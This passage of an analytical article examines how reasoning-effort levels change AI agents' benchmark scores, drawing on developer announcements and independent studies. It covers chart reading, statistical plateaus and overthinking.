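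At the full launch in July, it was possible to work out one effort gap from the text. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives a top score of 53.6 for Sol on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long professional tasks from 55 fields. This is 13.1 points above Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, so Fable 5 must have scored 40.5. At medium effort, Sol beat Fable 5 by 11.4 points, which puts it at 51.9. The gap between medium and Sol's best setting is therefore

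53.6 − 51.9 = 1.7 points.

The results table in the same announcement gives Sol 52.7% on this benchmark, not 53.6%, which shrinks the gap to 0.8 points. OpenAI may have used different runs or effort levels for the two figures, but the table doesn't name a level. With either figure, Sol seems to have gained little above medium effort on this test. The gain from low to medium could have been much larger, but the text gives no score for low.

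The launch also included charts for "ultra", in which four agents work in parallel by default. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Sol scored 88.8% on its own and 91.9% in ultra. Its score rose from 90.4% to 92.2% on BrowseComp, which tests web research, and from 71.2% to 74.3% on SEC-Bench Pro, another security benchmark. These gains of 2 to 3 points come from adding agents, so they don't belong on an effort curve for a single agent.

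### Anthropic

Anthropic introduced its effort parameter with Claude Opus 4.5. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* compares the model with the older Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified at two effort levels. At medium effort, Opus 4.5 matched Sonnet 4.5's best score with 76% fewer output tokens. At its highest effort level, it scored 4.3 percentage points higher than Sonnet 4.5 with 48% fewer output tokens.

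We can take Sonnet out of the comparison. Suppose it used 100 tokens. Opus 4.5 then used 24 at medium and 52 at its highest level, so the higher level gained about 4.3 points for

52 / 24 ≈ 2.2 times the output tokens.

This is the clearest figure either developer has published for how score relates to effort. It is approximate, since scores described as matching could differ by a few tenths of a point. It also covers only output tokens, so the total cost may have risen by a different factor.

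Anthropic said that max effort improves Opus 4.7's results on very hard problems, but with diminishing returns and more risk of overthinking. It recommended xhigh for most coding and agentic work because max can lead to "runaway token usage" on long runs. The guidance includes no scores, so it doesn't show how large the gain from max effort was or on which tasks overthinking made results worse.

The performance charts in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* focus mainly on effort. The announcement covers several agentic benchmarks. Frontier-Bench tests difficult technical work, CursorBench tests coding, and OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests whether a model can complete business tasks from start to finish. Almost all the scores are in the images, and the text mostly compares Opus 5 with other models.

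Some of these comparisons mention effort levels without showing how effort changes a model's score. For example, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 passed more AutomationBench tasks at its lowest effort than any other model did, but this doesn't show how much Opus 5 improves with more effort. If every other model scored below 20%, the statement would be true whether Opus 5 went from 21% at low to 22% at max or from 21% to 40%. On CursorBench, Anthropic says that Opus 5 did better than all other models at a given cost on high, xhigh and max. It makes no such claim for low and medium, so that end of the chart is worth checking for readers interested in cheap runs.

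According to its footnote on Frontier-Bench, Anthropic ran the benchmark itself in the mini-SWE-agent harness and averaged five attempts per task. When a safety classifier blocked a request to Opus 5, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead, so some points on the "Opus 5" curve may include work by Opus 4.8. If longer runs trigger the classifier more often, Opus 4.8 would do more of the work at high effort, which could make the curve look flatter than it would with Opus 5 alone. Anthropic doesn't give the share of blocked requests at each effort level, so this is only a possibility.

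### Google

Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 plots scores against the thinking budget for competition mathematics, science questions and coding problems with a single answer. None of these tasks is agentic. The report is therefore good evidence that a larger budget helped Gemini 2.5 on self-contained problems, but it doesn't measure the budget's effect on an agent that has to search a repository or deal with a customer.

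Google doesn't seem to have published agentic benchmark scores for each thinking level of Gemini 3 or its successors either. Gemini's agentic scores are usually reported as single numbers. For example, Willison gives 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 table lists 70.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Neither source gives the thinking level used.

### How to read an effort chart

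An effort chart usually has one line per model, with a point for each effort level. The vertical axis shows the score, and the horizontal axis shows output tokens, cost or time.

The horizontal axis is often logarithmic, which means that equal distances stand for equal multiples. The distance from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens is the same as from 20,000 to 40,000. This makes it possible to fit low and max on one chart, but it also makes the expensive end look cheaper than it is. A straight line on such a chart follows the formula

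score = a + b · log₂(N),

where N is the number of tokens and b is the number of points gained each time N doubles. The line looks like steady progress, but every further b points cost twice as many tokens as the last.

With Opus 4.5, going from 24 to 52 tokens, in the units used above, raised the score by 4.3 points and took 28 extra tokens. Another step of the same width on the chart would end at about 113 tokens, an increase of 61. If it also raised the score by 4.3 points, the two steps would look identical on the chart, but the second would take more than twice as many extra tokens.

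Reading a value off a logarithmic axis also takes some care. If a point lies a fraction f of the way from a mark at L to a mark at R, its value is

L × (R / L)^f.

On a logarithmic axis, the point halfway between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens is about 32,000. A reader who assumes the axis is linear would read it as 55,000.

A simpler problem is that the vertical axis may not start at zero. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76.5% at high effort and 77.9% at xhigh. On a bar chart with an axis from 76 to 78, the xhigh bar would be almost four times as tall as the high bar. With an axis from 0 to 100, most people would have trouble seeing a difference. A shortened axis is reasonable when the scores are close together, but readers should look at the numbers on the axis before the slope.

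A chart with output tokens on the horizontal axis leaves out the history that an agent has to reread at every step, so it can understate the cost of high effort. A chart of cost includes that input, but its values depend on prices and caching.

The costs and times in OpenAI's charts for GPT-5.6 are estimates. OpenAI simulated them offline based on how its models behave in production, and it warns that real results may differ substantially. It simulated time at its fast API speeds but cost at regular prices, so a customer who pays the regular price may wait longer than the chart suggests. In the charts for several agents in parallel, OpenAI counts only the main agent's time but adds up the tokens and cost of all the agents. Ultra can therefore look much better on a chart of time than on a chart of cost.

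When OpenAI has a rival's score but not its tokens, time or cost, it draws a horizontal dotted line at that score on these charts. The line represents a single score at an unknown position on the horizontal axis, so it doesn't show whether the rival improves with more effort.

It also matters which benchmarks the developer chose to plot. GPT-5's results on long documents and on scientific charts, both from the same announcement, would give opposite impressions of how much effort matters. A developer has a reason to show tasks where more effort helps if it wants to sell a new top level, and tasks where low effort is almost as good if it wants to advertise a cheap model. The charts can still be accurate, but their tasks aren't a random sample of what customers will do with the model. Results in an announcement that barely change with effort may deserve more attention than results that rise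 steeply.

Developers also choose the harness, and they tend to know which one suits their model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, OpenAI reports 88.8% for Sol, while the best score Sun and colleagues got at any effort level was 85.4%, from one run per task in a different harness. The difference could be due to the harness, the effort level or luck. Smaller settings also affect scores. OpenAI found that a context window of 256,000 tokens raised o4-mini's score on SWE-bench Verified by about 3% but o3's by less than 1%. It ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with compaction, which shortens the agent's history when the context window fills up. Because runs at higher effort produce longer histories, compaction could raise scores more at xhigh than at low, in which case the curve would depend on the harness as well as the model.

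Raising the time limit alone from two hours to six increased the share of ExploitGym tasks that Sol solved from 24.9% to 33.7%. That gain of almost 9 points is far larger than any gap between effort levels calculable from OpenAI's announcements. OpenAI ran this test on a faster version of its API than the public one and then rescaled the times, so some points on its chart lie beyond the limit even though the runs stayed within it.

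Finally, the announcements print scores without margins of error, and they often don't give the number of runs. Sometimes a reader can work out a little from the score itself. A single run of 500 tasks can produce only multiples of 0.2%, because each task is worth that much. The scores of 76.5% and 77.9% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max aren't multiples of 0.2, so each must be an average of at least two runs. That is reassuring, but two runs wouldn't be enough to establish a difference of 1.4 points. If the model varies between runs as much as the open-weight models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting such a gap requires about

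2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / 1.4)² = 18 runs

at each level. Unless OpenAI made many more runs than is usual, the step from high to xhigh may have been worth nothing, or perhaps 3 or 4 points.

### Headline tables

Most people see only one score per model and benchmark, in a table or a news article, and never see the curves. OpenAI usually takes this score from a high effort level, while many users get a lower effort level. The last row of the table below uses the Coding Agent Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several coding benchmarks.

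| Model | Headline score | Effort for that score | Default or recommended effort | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 48.9% on SWE-bench Verified | high | medium in ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 | 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified | high | medium by default | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3% on SWE-bench Verified | high | none by default | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified | xhigh | medium recommended for most tasks | OpenAI |
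| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 on the Coding Agent Index | max | not given in the announcement; ChatGPT offers medium and higher | OpenAI |

GPT-5.1 is the most extreme case, because its default turns reasoning off.

Testing at the highest effort level makes sense when the goal is to measure the best a model can do, and Anthropic recommends max effort for this purpose. But the result can mislead readers who take it as a forecast of how the model will perform at its default setting. The size of the error is usually unknown, because the developer hasn't published the default score.

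A table can also mix effort levels. OpenAI's table for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max compares the new model at xhigh with the older GPT-5.1-Codex at high, and about a third of the 4.2-point difference on SWE-bench Verified comes from the additional effort level. The column headings in that table include the effort levels, but those in the GPT-5.6 tables give only model names, which are not enough to interpret two of the results. The announcement's text lists 92.2% on BrowseComp as the score for "GPT‑5.6 Sol", but in the table this score belongs to ultra, and Sol on its own has 90.4%. For ExploitGym, the table compares Sol's 33.7%, from runs of up to six hours, with 15.1% for GPT-5.5, which the text describes as a result under the two-hour limit. Sol scored 24.9% with two hours.

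A small difference in reasoning effort can change which model ranks first. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out, Willison noted that its score of 77.9% put OpenAI at the top of SWE-bench Verified, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 77.2%. At high effort, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76.5%, which would have placed it second.

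## Where independent measurements keep rising and where they flatten

Independent researchers publish numbers for many of the scores that developers show only in charts, and the curves they find have quite different shapes. GPT-5.6 Luna improves at every effort level tested on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while Gemini 3.8 Flash stops improving at medium effort on a benchmark of business data work. We need a rule for deciding when a curve is flat before we ask why the shapes differ.

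### A working definition of a plateau

Developers space their effort levels unevenly, so points gained per level are a poor guide. One step may triple the tokens and the next may add a third. A fairer measure is the gain per doubling of tokens,

(s₂ − s₁) / log₂(N₂ / N₁),

where s₁ and s₂ are the scores at the lower and higher level, and N₁ and N₂ are the tokens used. The curve has a plateau between two levels if this gain can't be told from zero, meaning that its 95% interval includes zero. To get the interval, take the one for the task-by-task difference in score and divide it by the same logarithm.

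Small tests will show apparent plateaus almost everywhere because their confidence intervals are wide. Anyone who reports a plateau should therefore give the upper end of the confidence interval for the gain, which is roughly the largest gain the test could have missed.

*GameASG-Bench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on building 47 browser games from written specifications. A game counts as a success only if it passes every source-code check and every required gameplay check. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was run once per game at each of three effort levels, with Claude Code as the harness.

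| Effort | Games that passed every required check | Core gameplay checks passed | Reasoning tokens per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 of 47 (14.9%) | 71.7% | 37,699 |
| High | 19 of 47 (40.4%) | 82.7% | 138,232 |
| Max | 18 of 47 (38.3%) | 86.7% | 189,210 |

From low to high effort, the score rises by 25.5 points with 3.67 times as many reasoning tokens. That is 1.87 doublings, so the gain is about 13.6 points per doubling. We can't tell from the counts which games the agent solved at both levels. In the worst case, it solved none of the seven games at high effort that it had solved at low, which would mean 19 gains and 7 losses. The McNemar test would still give p of about 0.03.

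From high to max, the score falls by one game for 1.37 times the tokens. This meets the definition of a plateau, but it could hide a large gain or loss. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same model at max effort in a second harness, it again solved 18 games, but only ten of them were the same, so 16 outcomes changed. If about as many change between high and max, the 95% interval for the difference in score runs from roughly −19 to +15 points. Because the step is only 0.45 of a doubling in tokens, the interval per doubling is wider, at about −43 to +33 points. Had the agent kept gaining 13.6 points per doubling, it would have solved about 22 of the 47 games at max instead of 18, a shortfall too small to show that the gains slowed.

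The pass rate on core gameplay checks, by contrast, shows no slowdown. It rises by 5.9 points per doubling from low to high and by 8.8 from high to max. The two scores can disagree because each game has about 11 core checks and fails the strict score if it misses even one. At max, the agent passed roughly 20 more core checks across all the games, apparently in games that still failed something else. The strict score matters to someone who needs a finished game, but the core-check pass rate is a more sensitive measure of whether extra effort still has an effect.

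### Terminal-Bench 2.1, level by level

The fullest independent table of agent scores by effort level comes from Sun and colleagues, who ran eight models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, once per task at each effort level. Brackets show 95% intervals. The last column gives scores at xhigh effort for the GPT-5.6 models and Claude Sonnet 5, and at max effort for the others.

| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh or max |
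|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3 (30–50) | 49.4 (39–60) | 52.8 (43–63) | 62.9 (53–72) | 70.8 (61–79) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.7 (50–70) | 65.2 (55–74) | 68.5 (58–77) | 74.2 (64–82) | 74.2 (64–82) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3 (56–75) | 76.4 (67–84) | 76.4 (67–84) | 85.4 (77–91) | 82.0 (73–89) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.3 (65–83) | 57.3 (47–67) | 64.0 (54–73) | 70.8 (61–79) | 75.3 (65–83) |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.4 (48–68) | — | — | 71.9 (62–80) | 71.9 (62–80) |
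| Kimi K3 | — | 77.5 (68–85) | — | 80.9 (72–88) | 73.0 (63–81) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.2 (55–74) | 56.2 (46–66) | — | 64.0 (54–73) | 69.7 (59–78) |
| Inkling | 42.7 (33–53) | 31.5 (23–42) | 29.2 (21–39) | 36.0 (27–46) | 37.1 (28–47) |

The comparisons here start at the lowest effort level with reasoning on, because turning reasoning off changes more than the amount of reasoning. Sonnet 5, for example, did as well with no reasoning as it did at xhigh.

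Luna and Sonnet 5 improve at every step, by 21 and 18 points in total. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also improves, by 13.5 points from low to max. Terra gains 9 points but stops improving at high. Sol scores best at high and finishes only 5.6 points above its score at low. GLM-5.2 solves 64 tasks at both of its reasoning levels, and Kimi K3 solves seven fewer tasks at max than at high.

Between Sol's high and xhigh levels, 13 task outcomes changed. With 13 changes, one level has to finish at least nine tasks ahead to pass the 5% threshold. Of the steps between neighbouring levels in the table, only Luna's rise from medium to high reaches nine, though Sol's rise from medium to high comes close at eight. By the definition, every other step is a plateau, including all three of Sonnet 5's, even though Sonnet 5 solves 16 more tasks at xhigh than at low, a gain that is hard to attribute to chance. Testers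 should therefore look at the whole range before trying to find where the rise stops.

The table has no token counts, but Sun and colleagues give the change in cost for tasks that a model solves at every level. From low to xhigh, cost rises by a factor of 2.51 for Sol and 3.04 for Sonnet 5. With cost as a proxy for tokens, Sol gains about 4 points per doubling, which is indistinguishable from zero, and Sonnet 5 gains about 11.

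The researchers didn't test the GPT-5.6 models or Sonnet 5 at max effort because it was too expensive, so this table doesn't show whether Luna's score would have kept rising. Timeouts may also partly explain why Sol's and Terra's scores flattened. The same study's SWE-bench Pro results are less reliable evidence of plateaus because answer leakage lets agents find the reference solution.

### Longer jobs

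On DeepSWE, whose 113 engineering tasks take longer, every model that appears in both tests gains more between low and xhigh effort. The benchmark's developers released four mini-swe-agent runs of each task at each effort level. Sun and colleagues used these runs to calculate how often an agent succeeds within two attempts at the same level. The agent makes the second attempt only if the first fails, and the cost includes both.

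| Model and levels | Solved at lower level | Solved at higher level | Cost per task | Points per doubling of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low and xhigh | 2.8% | 70.6% | $0.03 and $0.43 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low and xhigh | 34.7% | 72.0% | $0.61 and $2.38 | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low and xhigh | 59.6% | 79.9% | $1.69 and $6.04 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low and xhigh | 43.8% | 64.2% | $3.81 and $17.61 | 9.2 |
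| GLM-5.2, high and max | 52.7% | 61.5% | $4.78 and $6.14 | 24.4 |

The single-attempt pass rate is between half of each figure and the full figure. We can calculate Luna's rate at low effort more precisely. It solved only five tasks, and the only combination of results that gives 2.8% is two tasks solved twice and three solved once. That makes 7 successes in 452 runs, or about 1.5%. At xhigh, Luna's pass rate must be at least 35%, so testing it only at low effort would wrongly suggest that it can't do this kind of work.

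For Sonnet 5 and Sol, the number of tasks solved in at least one of four runs had stopped rising by high effort. Sonnet 5 solved 90 of the 113 tasks at high and 85 at xhigh. Sol gained two tasks from high to xhigh and lost three. GLM-5.2 gained 18 tasks from high to max and lost eight, which suggests a real increase but isn't conclusive (p ≈ 0.08).

But counting tasks solved at least once doesn't measure how reliably an agent solves them. If an agent solves a task in one of four runs at high effort and in all four at xhigh, the count stays the same while the pass rate on that task quadruples. Sol and Sonnet 5 could have become more reliable at xhigh without solving any new tasks.

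*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a different kind of long job, using a simulated food delivery company in New York. Each agent gets the company's data warehouse, which has 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows. The 210 tasks include banning fraudulent accounts, forecasting costs and dividing a bonus budget among couriers. The grader has access to the true state of the simulated company, so it can score a ban list by the losses it would prevent. A perfect score is 100.

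The GPT-6 and Claude models improved at every effort step. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 17.0 points from low to medium, 5.9 from medium to high and 4.0 from high to xhigh, where it scored 59.5. These figures imply a score of 32.6 at low. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained much more over the last two steps, with 14.9 points from medium to high and 11.5 from high to xhigh, where it scored 51.8. Opus led Sonnet by about 15 points at high but by less than 8 at xhigh, so a comparison that stopped at high would have made its lead look much larger.

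Several other models flattened early. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 8.6 points from low to medium (interval 4.9 to 16.3), with no detectable gain after that. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max gained 5.2 points over the same step and then also levelled off. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 changed by less than 2 points past medium. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by contrast, changed only at xhigh.

The models whose scores stopped rising still made many model calls. At their highest settings, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 197 calls per task and Muse Spark averaged 250, compared with 82 for Opus 5.5. More than half of what Muse Spark spent on database queries went to tasks on which it scored below 5.

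In many of the failures on Argo-Bench, the agent carefully analyzed the wrong thing. In one task, it has to work out how many location reports the couriers' app sends. The app sends check-ins from idle couriers every half hour, but the data warehouse keeps only the hourly ones. Of 47 completed runs across models and settings, 46 missed this or failed to correct for it. Only Sonnet 5.5 at xhigh effort added the missing reports back. This was one run of one task, so it may have been luck, but a further check can catch this sort of mistake.

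More effort was also a weak substitute for a clear instruction. In one family of budget tasks, Tomitsuka and colleagues added a note saying what the courier bonuses were for and that the data contained a randomised comparison. The average score over all settings rose 43 points, from 18.5 to 61.7. By comparison, Opus 5.5 gained 27 points on the whole benchmark when its effort was raised from low to xhigh.

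These gains are per level, so they can't fairly be compared between models whose levels use different amounts of reasoning. Each task also had only one run per setting, so the intervals, about 2 to 8 points either way for each score, reflect the choice of tasks but not the variation between runs. Opus 5.5's last gain of 4 points could be mostly noise, though Sonnet 5.5's last gain of 11.5 points is less likely to be.

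### Plateaus caused by limits and ceilings

Gemini 3.1 Pro has one of the flattest average curves, and a time limit may well be part of the reason. *Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on twelve research problems from particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience. The agent works offline for up to an hour and submits code or predictions, which are scored from 0 to 1 on a measure that researchers in the field already use. In a pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro was run at three effort levels, mostly three times per problem at each level.

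| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the twelve problems | 0.272 | 0.484 | 0.484 |
| Median of the twelve problems | 0.190 | 0.333 | 0.499 |
| Top-quark problem, 1 hour | 0.806 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Top-quark problem, 2.5 hours | 0.802 | 0.85 | 0.941 |

The mean rises by 0.21 from low to medium and does not rise after that. Based on the published standard deviations, the random error on each change is about ±0.08 or 0.09. This estimate is rough because three runs are too few to measure the spread well, but it suggests that the slowdown after medium was real for these problems under these limits.

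From medium to high effort, the mean score is exactly flat, but the median keeps rising. The score fell on five problems and held steady or rose on the other seven, and the changes canceled out in the mean. On a problem about inferring the Sun's magnetic field from real observations, the score rose from about 0.3 to 0.81. On classifying autism from brain scans, it fell from 0.327 to zero in all three runs. One problem already had a perfect score at medium, so it could not improve. It would therefore be misleading to conclude from the flat mean that effort stops helping at medium.

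The last two rows of the table show the top-quark problem, which asks the agent to tell particle jets produced by top quarks from ordinary ones, under short and long limits. The plateau disappeared when Avanesyan and colleagues reran the problem with 2.5 hours instead of one, twice the tokens and 2.5 times the messages. Scores at low and medium effort hardly changed, while the score at high effort rose from 0.84 to 0.941. High-effort runs ranged from 0.652 to 0.931 under the short limits, while all three scored between 0.937 and 0.946 under the long ones.

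This result comes from a single problem with three runs per cell, and the longer runs also used a different connection to the model, so the limits may not fully explain it. The researchers later revised several tasks and fixed the agents' access to graphics processors, so the pilot's absolute scores are out of date. But limits clearly mattered in their main study too, where the one-hour cap ended 15 of 36 runs for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2 of 36 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A curve measured under that cap would probably flatten sooner for DeepSeek, even if the model could keep improving with more time.

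Limits on turns can lower scores even more. At max effort on GameASG-Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced 7 successful games with a nominal budget of 30 turns, 13 with 60 and 18 with 120. With 30 turns, only 10 of the 47 games reached evaluation. With 120 turns, all 47 did, so unfinished games don't explain why results at that budget stayed flat from high to max effort.

The opposite problem occurs when the agent can finish the test. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 tools with meaningless names, so an agent has to find out what each tool does by trying it. An episode has five tasks, with up to 100 actions per task, and counts as complete only if the agent solves all five. In a harder version, a quarter of the names move to different tools between tasks.

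Over 20 episodes per setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate rose from 55% at low effort to 100% at high effort with stable tools, and from 10% to 90% when the tools changed. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 85% to 100% with stable tools and from 60% to 100% with changing tools. With changing tools, it had already reached 95% at medium effort, so high effort could add at most 5 points.

The scoring makes these gains look steeper than they are. An agent with a 90% chance of solving each task will solve five in a row about 59% of the time. With a 98% chance, it will do so 90% of the time, so an 8-point gain per task becomes a 31-point gain per episode.

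The gain per doubling gives odd results here as well. With changing tools, Gemini used about 3,350 output tokens per solved task at every effort level. It solved 25 tasks at low effort and 98 at high, so its total use rose about fourfold, and the gain comes to about 41 points per doubling. All 18 of its failed episodes at low effort ended because it quit, so much of the benefit of the extra tokens was that the agent kept going. Sonnet 5 never quit, and its failures at low effort were long searches that ran out of actions. It used about 1.19 million tokens in total at low effort and 1.17 million at high. Its score rose by 40 points with no extra tokens, so the formula would divide by roughly zero. In a case like this, it is better to report the score and the tokens separately.

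### What predicts where a curve flattens

Model strength may explain why some scores rise more than others with reasoning effort. OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models allow a fairly clean test because they share a developer, a release and the names of their effort levels. From low to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, Luna, the weakest, gained 21 points, Terra gained 9 and Sol gained 5.6. On DeepSWE, Luna gained 68 points, Terra 37 and Sol 20.

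Stronger models gain less partly because they have fewer failures left to fix. To adjust for this, we can divide each model's net gain by the share of tasks it failed at low effort. On Terminal-Bench, the result is 42% for Luna, 26% for Terra and 24% for Sol. On DeepSWE, the figures are 70%, 57% and 50%. The adjustment shrinks the differences a good deal, but Luna, the weakest of the three, still gains the most from extra effort.

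Among models from different developers, those with lower scores don't always gain more from extra effort. On Argo-Bench, the two Claude models with the highest scores kept improving, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Max and Muse Spark stalled at less than half of Opus 5.5's final score. On Terminal-Bench, Inkling had the lowest score at low effort but gained less than 6 points.

Perhaps what matters is the difficulty of the tasks relative to the model. Suppose that a model's chance of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as tokens double. The gain per doubling is then approximately

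b · p(1 − p),

where p is the current success rate and b is a constant for the model and the kind of task. The gain is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to about a third of that at 0.1 or 0.9. Weak models would be flat because almost everything is too hard for them, and strong ones because little is left to solve. This would explain how strength can predict a plateau on one benchmark and continued gains on another.

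I doubt that how hard a model finds a benchmark explains enough of why its score keeps rising or flattens. At medium effort on Argo-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored about 25, close to the 26 at which Gemini 3.8 Flash levelled off. With more effort, Sonnet gained another 26 points, while Gemini had no detectable gain. Their scores on the same tasks had been nearly equal, so the difference isn't due to how hard they found the benchmark on average.

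The evidence that extra effort helps more on longer tasks is also mixed. Sol gained about 4 points per doubling of cost on Terminal-Bench and about 11 on DeepSWE, which has longer tasks, but Sonnet 5 gained about 11 on Terminal-Bench and 9 on DeepSWE. The two benchmarks also differ in harness, time limits and difficulty, and the DeepSWE figures allow a second attempt, so even Sol's difference could have another cause. None of these studies varied task length alone.

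The remaining explanation is the developer's training, which has some support on Argo-Bench, where the models that improved at every step came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Strength alone doesn't explain the pattern, because GPT-6 Luna also improved at every step but scored only 15.0 at its highest setting, well below Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both companies may plausibly have trained their models to make better use of extra reasoning in long agentic work, but this is conjecture, since neither has disclosed enough about its training to check. Gemini 3.1 Pro's large gains on ScrambleToolBench also show that a Google model can benefit a lot from effort on some agentic tasks.

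Another possible explanation is that some developers set their effort levels closer together. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used only 37% more reasoning tokens at max than at high on GameASG-Bench, and GLM-5.2 cost 44% more at max than at high on the DeepSWE tasks it solved at both levels. On most benchmarks, scores would look flat across steps this small even if the model were still improving at a good rate per token. The easiest way to check whether this explains Gemini 3.8 Flash's plateau on Argo-Bench would be to compare its token counts at medium and high. If they are nearly the same, the plateau reflects Google's choice of levels, but if the model uses three times as many tokens at high, the extra reasoning is adding very little.

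## When higher effort lowers the score

Since early 2025, researchers have reported cases in which an agent scores worse with more reasoning. Most of these drops are small enough that they could be due to chance. A few have a plausible cause, such as an environment that keeps changing while the agent thinks. The largest drops may come from how testers label the settings.

### Overthinking

In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) examined agents' trajectories on SWE-bench Verified for overthinking, which they define as relying too much on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. It takes three forms: planning at length but doing very little, issuing several actions at once without waiting for the result of the first, and stopping because the agent has concluded, without checking, that the bug is fixed or can't be fixed.

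The study ran 19 models in the OpenHands harness and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each trajectory from 0 to 10 for overthinking. The judge didn't know whether the run had solved the issue. The paper reports 3,908 trajectories in its results section but 4,018 in its abstract. As a check, four human experts scored 20 of the trajectories, and their scores correlated strongly with the judge's.

Models that overthought more solved fewer issues. Each additional point on the overthinking score was associated with a share of issues solved that was 7.9 percentage points lower for reasoning models and 15.9 points lower for models without special training in reasoning.

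These correlations don't show that overthinking causes failure, and they are even weaker evidence about effort. They compare whole models, which differ in many other ways. Within two model families, the smaller models overthought more, and smaller models also tend to write worse code, so size alone could produce much of the pattern. The overthinking score also partly measures failure itself. The judge gives 8 to 10 points to an agent that stops early after concluding that the problem is too hard, and such a run will nearly always fail, whatever made the agent give up.

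Cuadron and colleagues varied effort for only one model, OpenAI's o1, but for that model higher effort went with more solved issues and less overthinking. o1 solved 29.1% of issues at high effort, with an average overthinking score of 2.43, and 21.0% at low effort, with a score of 2.77. The text describes the low-effort overthinking score as 35% higher, but the printed averages differ by about 14%.

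The interface affected o1's results more than effort did. At high effort, o1 solved 47.7% of issues when it called tools through OpenAI's structured format instead of writing commands as text, and its overthinking score fell to 1.05. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format explains the whole gain, because it added only 5 points on a separate test of tool use. Still, the harness may have caused some of what looked like a flaw in the model's reasoning.

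As a remedy, they also tested running o1 twice on each issue at low effort and keeping the run with the lower overthinking score.

| o1 configuration | Issues solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One run at low effort | 21.0% | $400 |
| Best-scored of two runs at low effort | 27.3% | $800 |
| Best-scored of three runs at low effort | 30.3% | $1,200 |
| One run at high effort | 29.1% | $1,400 |

Picking one of the low-effort runs at random would solve about 21%, so the overthinking score helps separate good runs from bad ones. But a judge can recognise a failing run without identifying the cause. The abstract's claim of almost 30% better performance at 43% lower cost also mixes two baselines. It measures the improvement against one low-effort run and the saving against one high-effort run. That high-effort run solved slightly more issues than the better-scored of two low-effort runs. The $800 is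 exactly the price of two low-effort runs, so it seems to leave out the cost of running the judge.

### Counting rises and falls

The most quoted evidence against high effort comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which reports 21,730 agent runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. According to the abstract, higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy "in the majority of runs". Sun and colleagues repeat the claim in that form.

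The results section reports a weaker result, that accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. The appendix leaderboard tables, restricted to the harnesses in the main analysis, show that accuracy fell in 17 comparisons (47%, less than a majority), tied in 4 and rose in 15.

| Model | Settings compared | Rose | Tied | Fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | low and high effort | 6 | 2 | 4 | +4.1 points |
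| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no reasoning and 4,096 tokens | 6 | 0 | 6 | −0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no reasoning and 4,096 tokens | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | no reasoning and 4,096 tokens | 3 | 1 | 6 | −2.4 |
| All | | 15 | 4 | 17 | +0.4 |

Even 21 out of 36 would be unremarkable, because fair coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 40% of the time. The usual test leaves out ties, and comparing the 17 falls with the 15 rises gives a p-value of about 0.86. The comparisons also share models and tasks, so they carry less information than 36 independent coin tosses.

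Only the o4-mini rows compare two effort levels, and in those rows the score rises with higher effort more often than it falls. The Claude rows compare no reasoning with a thinking budget of 4,096 tokens, which is small for a long agent run. LiteLLM assigned that value to "high" for Anthropic's models.

Some scores changed a lot, in either direction. On 307 competitive programming problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, o4-mini rose from 30.9% at low effort to 58.0% at high effort, far more than chance would explain. The largest fall was on the airline tasks of Tau-bench, where Opus 4.1 went from solving 27 of 50 tasks to solving 16. A rough test gives p of about 0.03 for this fall on its own, but among 36 comparisons we should expect about one result that extreme by chance.

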